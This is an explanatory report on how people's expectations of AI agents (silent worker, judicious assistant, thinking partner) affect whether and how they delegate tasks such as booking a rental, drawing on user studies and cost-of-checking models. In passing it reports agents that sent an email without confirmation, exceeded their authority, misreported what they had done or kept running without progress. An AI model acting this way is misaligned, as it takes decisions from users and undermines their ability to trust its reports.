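# How users' mental models of what an AI agent should be shape whether they delegate tasks to it

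## What a mental model of an agent is, and what it means to delegate to one

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of several steps by acting in software for a user. It may search websites, fill in forms, send messages and make payments. A computer use agent does this through the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. People have different ideas of what an agent should be. Some want a worker that finishes the job out of sight. Others want an assistant with judgement or a partner to think with, and some do not want software to act for them at all. These ideas are part of a person's mental model of the agent, which also includes their beliefs about what it does, how it works and what it will do next. They affect whether the person delegates to the agent, that is, gives it a task and some of the decisions involved to handle on their behalf.

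Booking a holiday rental illustrates the differences. It is an ordinary but long task: someone has to search the listings, compare prices, read reviews, write to a host, agree to the cancellation terms and pay a deposit. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which 20 people worked with an agent played by a hidden person. According to the technology news site 9to5Mac, the participants' task was either to book a vacation rental or to shop online.

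Suppose four people each need a place to stay for a week with their family in July, for at most 1,200 euros. Ines wants only a confirmation in her inbox, with no questions along the way. Karl wants an assistant that knows his habits, skips fifth-floor flats without a lift because his mother is coming, and never books a rate he cannot cancel. Ruth wants to explore the options with the agent until she can decide between the coast and the mountains. Omar enjoys choosing the place and would rather book it himself. All four could have the same agent and know equally well what it can do.

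### Mental models in psychology and design

The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that people think by running a small working model of the world in their heads. A person translates an outside event into symbols such as words or numbers, reasons from those to other symbols, and translates the result back into an action or a prediction. Such a model lets a person, in Craik's words, "react to future situations before they arise", as when an engineer judges whether a bridge will bear a train without building it. The model does not have to look like the thing it represents. Craik pointed to Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers that combines oscillations so that its output follows the height of the tide at a given place.

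More than 25 years later, Philip Johnson-Laird independently arrived at a theory of mental models, at first to explain how people understand what others tell them. According to *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024), people build models whose structure mirrors the situation and draw the conclusions that hold in all of them. The theory also predicts mistakes, because quick, intuitive models include what is true and leave out what is false. In one test item, people are told roughly that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. They are also told that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most conclude that she is looking at the TV. This does not follow, because the half about Mark may be the true one, and Jane could then be kneeling without looking at the TV. Someone who pictures an agent finding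 a flat, paying for it and forwarding the confirmation may have a mental model that similarly leaves out the possibility that the booking fails halfway.

Designers took up the term for a more practical purpose. Donald Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* distinguishes the conceptual model, an accurate and complete account of a device written by an engineer or teacher, from the mental model, which is what the user believes about the device. Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. Experienced users pressed the CLEAR key several times, though they knew this was not always necessary. One woman wrote down partial results because she feared wiping the calculator's memory. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices, and that they will do extra physical work to save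 mental work. A mental model need not be accurate, but it must let the user predict what the device will do.

### What it does, how it works and what it should be

The calculator users had beliefs about what the keys did and vaguer ones about what went on inside. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), on AI writing assistants, similarly notes that mental models can include both functional expectations and a deeper understanding of how a system behaves. Many people also have a view of what an agent should be to them, which few have of a calculator. An agent does work that a secretary, a travel agent or a friend might otherwise do.

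*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes how each kind of human relationship carries its own prescriptions and prohibitions, which shape what people judge appropriate from a partner in it. Conduct that suits a tutor, for example, may not suit an assistant. Popular stories about AI also supply roles, such as "companion" and "tool", as *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) points out. Experimenters can also induce different mental models by varying how they describe a system. The role expectation is the part of a mental model that covers what the agent should be and do for the user.

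A role expectation differs in kind from the other two beliefs because correct information may not change it. If Karl wrongly thinks the agent can read a cancellation policy, a single trial will show him his mistake, but Omar's wish to choose the flat himself is not a mistake that a trial could reveal. Some role expectations do rest on factual beliefs. Someone who keeps an agent away from a bank card only because they overestimate its error rate might change their mind after seeing better figures.

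*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports an experiment at Virginia Tech in which 20 computer science undergraduates carried out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can read files, run commands and send messages. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it. Most students judged the text adequate or good, but all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent it without checking with them. Their wish that it had asked first averaged 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four tasks. One student had explicitly told the agent to send the email, and so foresaw exactly what it would do, but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them, in case there was something to add or leave out. This student had no complaint about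 the agent's competence, but objected that it was not the agent's job to commit them to a message.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, and distinguish it from disappointment with bad output and from surprise at an action the user does not understand. The averages are less clear-cut than the single case, because the email also received the lowest success rating of the five tasks (3.70), so doubts about quality may explain some of the discomfort. No one turned the task down, since the researchers had assigned it, but the students wanted to withhold the last step from the agent.

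A larger survey found a similar pattern. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI agent to do, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, even with trust in the agent held constant. The association was small. Each additional point of worry went with about 0.08 of a point less automation, whereas each additional point of trust went with about 0.47 of a point more. Some members of the public therefore share Omar's reason for booking the flat himself, though doubts about the agent seem to matter more. The survey measured these associations at a single point in time, so it cannot establish causation.

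### How delegating differs from asking

The 1998 article *Designing for Human-Agent Interaction* sorted computer interfaces by two metaphors. In one, the computer is an intermediary that responds to requests. In the other, it presents an environment in which the user acts directly, such as a rental site where dragging a price slider removes flats from a map. In 1997, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes had a well-known debate about which of the two serves people better.

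A chatbot that only answers questions is a limited intermediary. It can recommend six flats, but the user still opens the listings, chooses one, writes to the host and pays. A poor recommendation does no damage until the user acts on it. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) observes that when a system can act on external systems, merely using it is an act of delegation.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) stress in *Babysitting AI Agents* that people who delegate a task hand over the labour and much of the discretion over how to do it, because instructions are short and leave most details unspecified. "Find us a flat near the beach for the second week of July, under 1,200 euros" leaves open whether the cleaning fee counts towards the limit, how long a walk still counts as near, and whether a cheaper non-refundable rate is acceptable. The agent decides these points unless it stops to ask, and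 it also decides how to report what it did.

The length of the task matters because a wrong date in the second step can pass unnoticed into the payment at the end. The agent's access matters too. To finish the booking, it needs the user's email, account and card, and Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that an agent with such access can spend money in unintended ways or leak an address or card number. Some of its actions also can't be undone, such as sending a message that the host then reads or paying a non-refundable deposit. The students at Virginia Tech saw a similar trade-off between capability and risk. Of the 20 students, 14 rated OpenClaw more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 rated it riskier.

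Because the user gives up discretion, an agent can complete a task and still disappoint the user. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that complained about how an agent had handled work entrusted to it, excluding cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the work. The complaints included agents that exceeded their authority, misreported what they had done, or kept running without making progress. People who post on Reddit are self-selected, and many of these forums are about programming, so the posts are better evidence of the variety of these failures than of their frequency.

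### What agents can do in late 2026

An agent's ability still limits what anyone can sensibly delegate to it, but agents have improved quickly. Several developers of leading models report scores above the human level on OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of computer use, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer benchmark from November, sets 300 long tasks across desktop, mobile and web environments. All three leading models in its comparison beat humans on Linux, but the best results were 33.5 percentage points below human performance on iOS and 25.6 below on macOS. The remaining errors can be hard to spot. In a banking task, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel task, an agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a booking the user needed was missing.

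Many of the studies of how people delegate used much weaker agents than today's, and Cheng and colleagues used a person in place of an agent. The findings on how often users had to rescue the work will therefore be dated. The findings on what users wanted the agent to be are probably less dated, although what people want may change as agents improve.

### Accepting, adopting and relying

A person can accept an agent, adopt it, or rely on it. Acceptance is willingness to delegate a task to the agent, whether stated in a survey or shown in behaviour. Adoption is starting to use the agent regularly. Reliance is leaving the agent's work as it is, or acting on it. Reliance is appropriate when it matches the quality of the work, so that the user keeps correct work and catches mistakes.

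The travel error from *OS-Omni* shows how acceptance, adoption and reliance can differ. Imagine that Ines and Karl each plan a tour of five towns. Both have said they would let an agent book it, and both use one every month, so they are equal in acceptance and adoption. Each receives five confirmations. Ines only counts them, so she doesn't notice that one town was booked twice and another was missed. Karl reads them, finds the same error and books the missing night. Ines relied on the agent too much. If Karl had also cancelled the four good bookings and redone them by hand, he would have relied on it too little, much like the woman who owned a calculator with a memory but wrote her partial results on paper.

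Surveys measure only stated acceptance. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, travel had the highest average acceptance of nine areas of life, at 2.40 out of 4. Respondents chose to hand over the entire task in 21.1% of the travel answers and none of it in 10.4%. These figures don't measure how many of the same people would let an agent use their payment card, or how many would then read the confirmation. The sample also leaned towards people comfortable with AI, as about 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

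### Seeing and stopping

Visibility is how much of the agent's activity the user can see, either while it works or afterwards. Control is the power to stop the agent, to approve or refuse a step, or to take over. *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1997) described what would make people comfortable with software that acted for them. They should have visibility, meaning that they could find out what the software had done and in what order. They should also have control, meaning that they could undo what it did and be sure it would do nothing expensive without their explicit permission. Cheng and colleagues also classify design questions about explaining an agent's activities separately from those about how the user can intervene.

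Designers can show users what an agent is doing without giving them control over it, and the reverse. The students at Virginia Tech had a chat window that displayed the agent's actions and reasoning, next to a terminal that listed its file operations. The email still went out because the process had no confirmation point, a step at which the agent stops until the user approves. Conversely, if Karl is asked to approve a booking without seeing the total price or the cancellation terms, he can refuse, but he has nothing to base a refusal on.

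People also ask for the two separately. One respondent in Wheeler and colleagues' study wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and just show proof afterward. Another wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming". For the rental, Karl would gladly skip the search but wants to give the final approval. Ruth needs to see the flats as they turn up, because she decides by looking at them. Omar keeps control by never handing the task over. Ines would like to hear nothing until the booking is done.

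## People who want the agent to work in the background without interrupting them

Ines treats an agent much as she would a dry cleaner. She hands over the job, does something else and collects the result. For her holiday rental, she wanted only a confirmation. Some participants in Cheng and colleagues' Wizard-of-Oz study similarly wanted no intermediate reports.

People delegate to save time and attention, and an agent that needs watching saves little of either. The user still sits in front of the screen, sometimes for longer than the job would have taken by hand. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who sets up a chain of tools and agents that extracts details from papers and analyses their abstracts without human involvement. The researcher gets more done and can concentrate on higher-level work, but this means "disengaging with the output", so the researcher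 should check the results selectively.

People can want an agent to work in the background without trusting it completely. Ines may accept that it will sometimes get things wrong and still think that watching for mistakes would be more trouble than the mistakes themselves.

### What interruptions cost

Long before AI agents existed, designers worried about software that demands attention. Bailey, Konstan and Carlis (2000) warned in *Measuring the Effects of Interruptions on Task Performance in the User Interface* that as people hand more control to the computer, a program that seeks their attention may interrupt them during another task.

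The timing of an interruption affects how much it slows people down. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short computer tasks, such as adding four numbers or counting words in a table. The study interrupted them with side tasks of about 20 seconds, such as choosing a headline for a news summary. One group received the side tasks halfway through a main task and the other received them between main tasks, so both did the same work. People interrupted halfway took 3% to 27% longer on the main task than they did without interruption, not counting the time spent on the side task. Adding numbers, for example, took 39 seconds instead of 31.5. Side tasks that arrived between main tasks caused no slowdown.

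The group interrupted halfway also made about twice as many errors, and their anxiety rose about twice as much. They made errors no more often in the interrupted tasks than in the uninterrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expected an interruption reserved some attention for it. If so, an agent that might ask a question at any moment takes up some of the user's attention even while it is silent.

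Even interruptions of a few seconds can make people lose their place in a task. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat seven steps in a fixed order and occasionally made them stop to type a few characters. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which students lost their place, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The students still performed the individual steps as accurately as before. Reading an agent's approval request and clicking "yes" can easily take that long.

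Interruptions are commonly thought to disrupt work because the goal of the suspended task fades from memory, fastest at the start of the interruption, and the person then has to reactivate it. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025) tested 48 students on a sequence of six steps that people tend to remember as two groups of three. Interruptions before the third step, inside a group, were more disruptive than interruptions before the fourth, where a new group began. However, according to Hirsch and colleagues' review, Adamczyk and Bailey found in *If Not Now, When?* that well-timed interruptions caused less annoyance and frustration but did not help people resume their work.

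In offices, the delays are much longer. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) logged the computer activity of 27 office workers for two weeks. After switching to their email in response to an alert, people took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of the applications they had left. Those who had responded at once then needed another 16 and a half minutes to get back to where they had been. These figures overstate the delay a single question from an agent would cause, because people who opened their inbox went on to read other messages and visit other programs. The times also varied widely. Even so, the workers did not want to turn alerts off altogether. They wanted to know what was coming in and decide when to deal with it.

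Waiting for the agent isn't restful either. According to research reviewed in *Counting the Wait* (2026), even short delays imposed by a machine can make people switch from working largely automatically to monitoring the work step by step.

A user who checks on the agent occasionally has to work out what has changed on its screen, then remember where they were in their own work. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, people tracked moving dots on a screen, and the longer they had been away, the more slowly and less accurately they resumed the task. After 30 seconds away, they did only slightly better than chance. Following an agent's progress is easier than tracking dots because the agent leaves a record, but the user still has to read it.

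### When delegation saves time

Delegating a task saves time when:

time to do it oneself > time to specify it + time to monitor it + (chance of an error × time to repair it)

Suppose Ines files an expense claim every month, which takes her 60 minutes by hand (all numbers in this example are invented). She can explain the task to an agent in 5 minutes, and the agent then works for 40 minutes. If she watches throughout, she catches every error immediately and fixes each one in 5 minutes. If she checks three times, each check takes her 4 minutes, including 3 to get back into her own work. She catches three out of four errors this way and needs 10 minutes to fix each. An error she misses reaches the accounts department and leads to 120 minutes of correspondence for her.

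| Invented example, in minutes | Specifying | Monitoring | Expected repair (20% of claims contain an error) | Total (20%) | Total (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full watching | 5 | 40 | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Occasional checks | 5 | 12 | 7.5 | 24.5 | 19 |
| No checks | 5 | 0 | 24 | 29 | 11 |

All three arrangements take less than the 60 minutes needed to do the task by hand, but watching every step saves the least time. It would still take 45 minutes if the agent never made a mistake. Occasional checks are best when one claim in five contains an error, and no checks are best when only one in twenty does. The two are equal at an error rate of about 14.5%. The case for letting the agent run unseen therefore gets stronger as agents improve, while people who watch every step gain almost nothing.

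Lijo (2026) states in *Counting the Bandages* that when a user watches or reviews an AI's work, the speedup can never exceed the time the task takes by hand divided by the time spent specifying, waiting and checking, however good the AI is. Letting the agent work in the background raises this limit because the user can do something else during the wait.

*GDPval* (2025), which compares AI models with human experts on professional tasks, shows how much of a model's speed advantage can be lost to checking its work. OpenAI's announcement described the models as roughly 100 times faster than the experts, but the benchmark's more realistic calculation adds the time an expert needs to review the output and redo failed work. According to Lijo, experts took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. Having OpenAI's GPT-5 try each task once and an expert redo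 the failures was only 1.12 times as fast as doing all the work by hand. Newer models fail less often than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, but even an instant and flawless model could not make the work more than 3.7 times as fast unless reviewing also became quicker.

Lijo also works out when checking an agent's results stops being worthwhile. Suppose an error, if there is one, takes κ minutes to find on average, so the first minute of checking finds it with a probability of about 1/κ. Finding it saves c − R minutes, where c is the time needed to deal with the error later and R is the time needed to repair it now. If a share q of the results contain an error, the first minute of checking saves q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. That is more than the minute spent only if q is above κ/(c − R). If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair now and 600 to deal with later, the threshold is 0.85%.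 Below that rate, the user should leave the work unchecked, even though each missed error takes ten hours to deal with.

People may switch abruptly between ways of working. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. For any given amount of checking, the worker's expected benefit changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so it is normally best to delegate all of them or none. A small difference in how well two people spot errors can lead one to check everything they delegate and the other to check nothing, even if neither is careless or mistaken about the agent.

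### The Sidekick study

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Michigan and Adobe, is the most direct test of background work with a computer use agent. The researchers began by surveying 15 users of tools that generate text, images or code, and interviewing three experts on computer use agents as they demonstrated their work. Twelve participants turned to other tasks while a tool ran, and one expert had an agent produce weekly stock charts in the background. But the tools gave few signs of progress, so people kept switching back to check. One did so constantly because they feared losing their flow. Others stayed with the tool for important tasks. People who returned after a long wait often had to scroll through logs or chat histories to find out what had happened.

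The researchers then built Sidekick, software that reports on an agent but doesn't act itself. While the agent works in the background, a small window shows a one-sentence summary, a picture of the agent's screen and a colour. A separate AI model compares the screen before and after each action to check whether the action had its intended effect. The window turns from green to yellow after more than three failures in a row, to orange after more than six, and to red after more than eight, when Sidekick also pauses the agent. When the user comes back, Sidekick replays what the agent did in a spoken summary with pictures. While the user watches, it reads the agent's reasoning aloud and marks the agent's clicks on the screen.

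Thirty participants, with an average age of 22.6, played teaching assistants who had to solve two-digit sums while also getting students' scores into a spreadsheet. A correct sum earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. A correct spreadsheet entry earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 12, and a blank scored 0. Each participant completed eight sessions of eight minutes. In the first and last, they did both jobs without an agent. In the other six, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied the scores, and the researchers had instructed it to put two random errors into each column of 16 entries. Participants used the agent with an ordinary chat window, with chat plus a side display of text summaries, or with chat plus Sidekick, for two sessions each and in varying order.

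| Average per session | No agent | Chat | Chat and text display | Chat and Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115.2 | 148.4 | 138.6 | 162.4 |
| Spreadsheet score | not compared | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Spreadsheet errors | not compared | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | not compared | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Workload rating | 63.8 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

Delegating helped even though the agent made deliberate mistakes. Participants scored significantly higher with chat or Sidekick than alone, and they reported a lower workload in all three agent conditions, with no significant difference among the three. One participant said that "you still have to check the agent", which made monitoring an extra task.

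Putting more information at the edge of the screen did not alone make background work easier. The text display did no better than plain chat, and its lead over working alone was not statistically significant. Some participants could not read the summaries while calculating. The display also never changed colour, which one participant said "made it seem everything was fine".

Sidekick clearly beat the text display in total score, but its lead over plain chat was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). It roughly halved the spreadsheet errors compared with chat, while scores on the sums did not differ significantly. Participants said that Sidekick made it easier to step in on time, but they did not trust the agent more with it, and a few found it distracting. One who preferred plain chat wanted "a simple, on-demand color cue".

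In all three agent conditions, participants switched between the two tasks about once every 40 seconds. They used the agent in the background but were not asked to leave it alone. The study therefore compares ways of monitoring an agent, and provides less evidence about using one without looking at it at all, as Ines wants to.

### When unchecked work breaks even

The scoring does, however, determine how accurate the agent had to be for its unchecked work to earn points. If a share p of its entries are correct, an unchecked entry earns 3p − 12(1 − p) points on average, or 15p − 12. Unchecked delegation therefore earns the same as leaving the spreadsheet blank when the agent is 80% accurate, and more when its accuracy is higher. One participant put the agent's accuracy at "roughly 80%", at which its unchecked work would have earned about zero points on average.

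The agent was in fact 87.5% accurate, with two errors in 16 entries. An unchecked column scored 18 points (42 for the correct entries minus 24 for the wrong ones), compared with 48 for a perfect column. Correcting one error gained 15 points, as much as solving 15 sums. Delegating without checking therefore still gained points, but checking could add up to 30 more.

If the agent had filled all three columns and the participant had never looked, the spreadsheet would have earned 54 points, about 25 fewer than participants averaged with chat. To make up the difference, someone who ignored the agent would have had to solve about 25 more sums per session than chat users, who earned roughly 70 points from sums. The study cannot show whether undivided attention would have let them solve that many more.

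The break-even accuracy rises with the penalty for errors. If the penalty for a wrong entry had been 97 points instead of 12, the agent would have needed to be right 97% of the time. When Chang and colleagues piloted the task, participants overlooked the errors when penalties were smaller and avoided using the agent when they were larger. This resembles the switching that Huang and colleagues predict, from unchecked delegation to checked delegation to doing the work by hand.

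### Errors that nobody notices

An error made in the background can go unnoticed until it has caused harm, as with the duplicate booking on Ines's tour of five towns. People who want background operation can answer that the agent should stay silent while things go well and alert them when something goes wrong. Sidekick offers some support for this, since it reduced errors without making people switch tasks more often, and 21 of the 30 participants said its colours helped them see when to step in.

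The colours suit some failures better than others, though, because they respond to a run of failed actions, such as repeated clicks on a button that does nothing. An agent that types a wrong score and moves on detects no failure, so two such mistakes in a column need not trigger even a yellow warning. The replay on the user's return may therefore have helped catch the planted errors as much as the colours did. Chang and colleagues credit both but did not test them separately. A green signal may also lead users to overlook errors that the software doesn't recognise.

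Signals are also interruptions. The experiments on timing suggest that a minor one should wait until the user reaches a break in their work, and Bailey and Konstan found that a delay of a few seconds could be enough. A warning that the agent is about to pay twice should be sent immediately.

Background work is harder to justify when someone else bears the consequences of mistakes. Ines deals with the accounts department herself, but a teaching assistant who enters a wrong grade may leave the student to discover it. Huang and colleagues show that workers who bear few of the consequences of an error can rationally delegate more and check less than their employer would want. Even when skipping checks makes sense for the user, it may not make sense once everyone affected is considered.

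The Sidekick results also come from an artificial setting. Errors came at a steady rate, and participants knew the penalties in advance and could compare every entry with a reference table. Real errors are often less regular and harder to recognise, and Lijo cautions that tests with planted errors can overstate how many a checker would catch. Chang and colleagues chose a simple spreadsheet task because the agents available in 2025 were only about 60% accurate even on basic tasks. Today's agents are much better, which favours leaving them alone, but we cannot tell from the study how well people would catch errors that occur once in several hundred entries.

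Users also need to know how often their agent errs on their kind of task. Overestimating its reliability wastes a lot of time. In Lijo's example with the 600-minute error, someone who checks as if the agent erred ten times less often than it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. Someone who underestimates the agent by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. Users learn the error rate by checking the agent's work. By Lijo's rule, Ines would have to check about 20 claims and find every one correct before she could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 14.5%, the level at which she can stop checking. At one claim a month, that would take more than a year and a half.

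## People who want an assistant with judgement or a partner to think with

Planning a family holiday involves far more decisions than Ines's expense claim, and Karl and Ruth both want an agent's help with them. Karl wants an assistant modelled on a human aide, one that knows his habits, fills the gaps in his instructions and uses discretion. Ruth wants a thinking partner that offers options, checks her reasoning and criticises her plans, but leaves the work and the final decision to her.

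People often confuse an assistant with judgement and a partner to think with, partly because words like "partner" can describe both. According to *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), a set of studies on software development, users who think an agent knows more than they do adopt a "partner" mindset and expect it to act as a tutor or expert. One user, for example, told the agent that it was the best interface designer and that Gen Z loved its designs. Ruth, by contrast, wants a partner to help with her own thinking rather than an expert to defer to.

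People with these two expectations give the agent different instructions. Karl can write "somewhere for the second week of July, my mother is coming" and expect the agent to rule out fifth-floor flats without a lift. He leaves details out on purpose, as he would with a longtime aide. Ruth can't write a full instruction because she doesn't yet know what she wants.

They also welcome different questions. Karl welcomes a question, such as whether his mother can manage a single flight of stairs, if the agent could not have worked out the answer and a wrong guess would cause serious problems. He expects it to remember whether he accepts non-refundable rates and not ask again. Ruth welcomes questions she had not thought of, such as whether the family would need a car in the mountains.

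The agent fails Karl when it guesses wrongly about something an aide would know, or asks him to make decisions he meant to delegate. It can fail Ruth even by booking an excellent flat on the coast, if she is still weighing up the mountains, because she wanted to make that choice herself. It also fails her if it agrees with everything she suggests.

### What companies advertise and what newcomers found

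Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, compared how AI agents are marketed with what people experience when they first use them. They began by reviewing 102 products that companies marketed to the general public as agents. The advertised uses fell into three groups: orchestration (operating other software for the user), creation (making slides, websites or documents) and insight (research, analysis and recommendations). The project page, *Why Johnny can't use agents* (2026), counts 87 products under insight, 33 under creation and 31 under orchestration, with some in several groups. The paper's more detailed tally does not quite match, with 98 under information retrieval alone, but it also shows far fewer products that operate software directly (18). The review relied on companies' claims, so it included Netflix and Spotify's AI DJ, which make recommendations but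 don't carry out tasks.

The researchers then watched 31 people in the United States use two products that do act for the user. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. OpenAI's Operator had a plain chat window with a small preview of the agent's browser. Manus showed a chat, a live view of the agent's computer and a detailed log. Each participant did two 20-minute tasks while thinking aloud. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk they would be willing to give, or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

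| Average usability score (0 to 100) | Operator | Manus | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 | 0.043 |
| Spending the 2,000 dollars | 84.2 | 71.2 | 0.184 |
| Slide making | 69.8 | 90.6 | 0.012 |

Participants mostly completed the tasks and rated both products well, though Shome and colleagues note that novelty may have helped. Only the difference for slides is convincing. Each score comes from 9 to 13 people, and the other differences would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Operator tried to build the slides on other companies' websites, which often blocked it.

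Despite the good ratings, Shome and colleagues identified five barriers. The agents' behaviour did not match users' mental models, the agents relied on trust they had not earned, and they did not adapt to different ways of working together. The agents also burdened users with too much communication and were poor at judging their own progress and limits.

The mismatch between participants' mental models and the agent began with the first message. Participants did not know how much to write, and many felt that everything depended on getting it right. Some treated the agent as a rigid tool and typed only the first step, which the agent took for the whole task. Others were surprised by how little they had to specify. One had expected to supply source material for the slides, but the agent did the research itself. These participants gradually came to see the agent less as a tool that needed step-by-step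 guidance and more "as if it were an administrative assistant", as one put it. They revised their view by trial and error, and only for the task they had tried. The participant who made the comparison also said that they normally built slides on their own, piece by piece, so learning that an agent can do more may not change what someone wants it to do.

A button labelled "Take Over" caused a more basic misunderstanding. Operator needed the user to sign in to Google Slides and then hand back control. One participant, who had expected to see an outline first, thought the agent wanted them to make the slides themselves: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". A human assistant who needed the user to sign in would explain why.

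The agents filled gaps in their instructions, as an assistant should, but they had to guess what users wanted. As one participant said, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". One holiday planner complained that the agent had never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool or the plaza. Another participant asked for a talk about bats and received a series of pictures with hardly any text, as though the participant were already an expert. Many people wanted to choose their own flights because their preferences about stops, departure times and frequent-flyer miles depended on one another and were hard to write down.

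Shome and colleagues found that some participants saw agents as "thought partners" and others saw them as tools for execution. One of the first group liked to do the groundwork personally and use AI to check that nothing was missing. The same person found the agent's progress reports overwhelming, so people who want to do the thinking themselves don't necessarily want to watch the agent work. Both products tended to work as if everyone wanted as little involvement as possible, delivering finished work that was hard to adjust. One participant said that removing one block of text seemed to take longer than creating the other seven slides, and several thought it would be quicker to start again. An agent with this default leaves someone like Ruth to accept its version or throw it away.

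The study does not report how many people held each view, and Karl, who wants an agent to carry out tasks with judgement, does not clearly fit either of its two groups. Some of its findings also reflect the products available at the time. Fourteen of the 31 participants had at least one technical error. When Operator failed, it generally froze without any message, and some people blamed their own computer. By the time the paper appeared in May 2026, OpenAI had merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent.

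### Whether agents can fill the gaps

Agents have long had trouble working out what users want when they don't say it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) cites the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who in 1999 listed "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" among the problems with agents.

Even people who use AI heavily write instructions as though it could not infer what they leave unsaid. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals at their own institution to brief a new team member on a project lasting several months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The briefs averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague. Participants gave the colleague goals and reasons, and trusted them to "read between the lines". They gave the AI detailed steps, approved sources and points at which it had to stop and report. One participant feared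 that an AI told to use a database would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. No one ran the briefs, so the study shows what people believed about AI systems of the GPT-5 generation, not how those systems would have performed.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer computer use agents running on nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A separate AI model played 44 invented users of different ages, incomes and expertise. It rewrote each of 74 tasks in the user's own words and answered the agent's questions. On average, the agents met 68.9% of a task's requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the users' versions.

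Poor guessing explained only some of the lost points. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on something the user had mentioned and still got it wrong. In another 11.2%, it stopped because the user had asked it to, and the automatic check counted this as a failure. In one hiring task, a simulated older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before any offer went out. The agent stopped before sending the offer and so failed the task, but the user gave it five out of five, as Karl probably would have.

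Li and colleagues tested two remedies that Karl might expect to help GPT-6 Astra, knowing the user and asking more questions, but neither was enough to recover the lost performance. The agents also chose their questions poorly, as only 24% of the 609 they asked across the study concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Real users may explain themselves better or worse than simulated ones, but these results suggest that even recent agents fall well short of an experienced aide.

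Good questions can also have a drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chat assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The researchers planted an error in two of the three recommendations each person received. For example, someone who said they would install the lock themselves might get a suitable model that took two weeks to arrive, although the task set a deadline of one week.

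People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading the recommendations (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of them unchanged (60%, compared with 46%). They accepted 52% of the recommendations that contained an error, compared with 39% in the other group, and were more likely to accept an error if it was in a part of the decision that the questions had covered. The recommendations they received also fitted their preferences better, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a more personal answer. In either case, users may not check an assistant's work enough when the assistant seems attentive.

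### Keeping the thinking with the user

Ruth wants to make a better decision and understand it, even though her way of working may save her no time. Measuring time saved suits Ines's expense claims, but it could make Ruth's approach look like a waste. One respondent in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues similarly wanted "a sounding board" for emotional distress, which isn't really a task someone can hand over and collect when finished.

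When people can design such partners, they mostly ask for help with thinking. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), participants created 54 AI partners, 43 to support higher-level thinking and 11 to help with wording. They also decided when a partner could comment, by setting a broad trigger for when the software should check the text and describing more specifically the situations that called for a comment. This is one way to address unwelcome questions, but it requires users to foresee when they will want to be asked.

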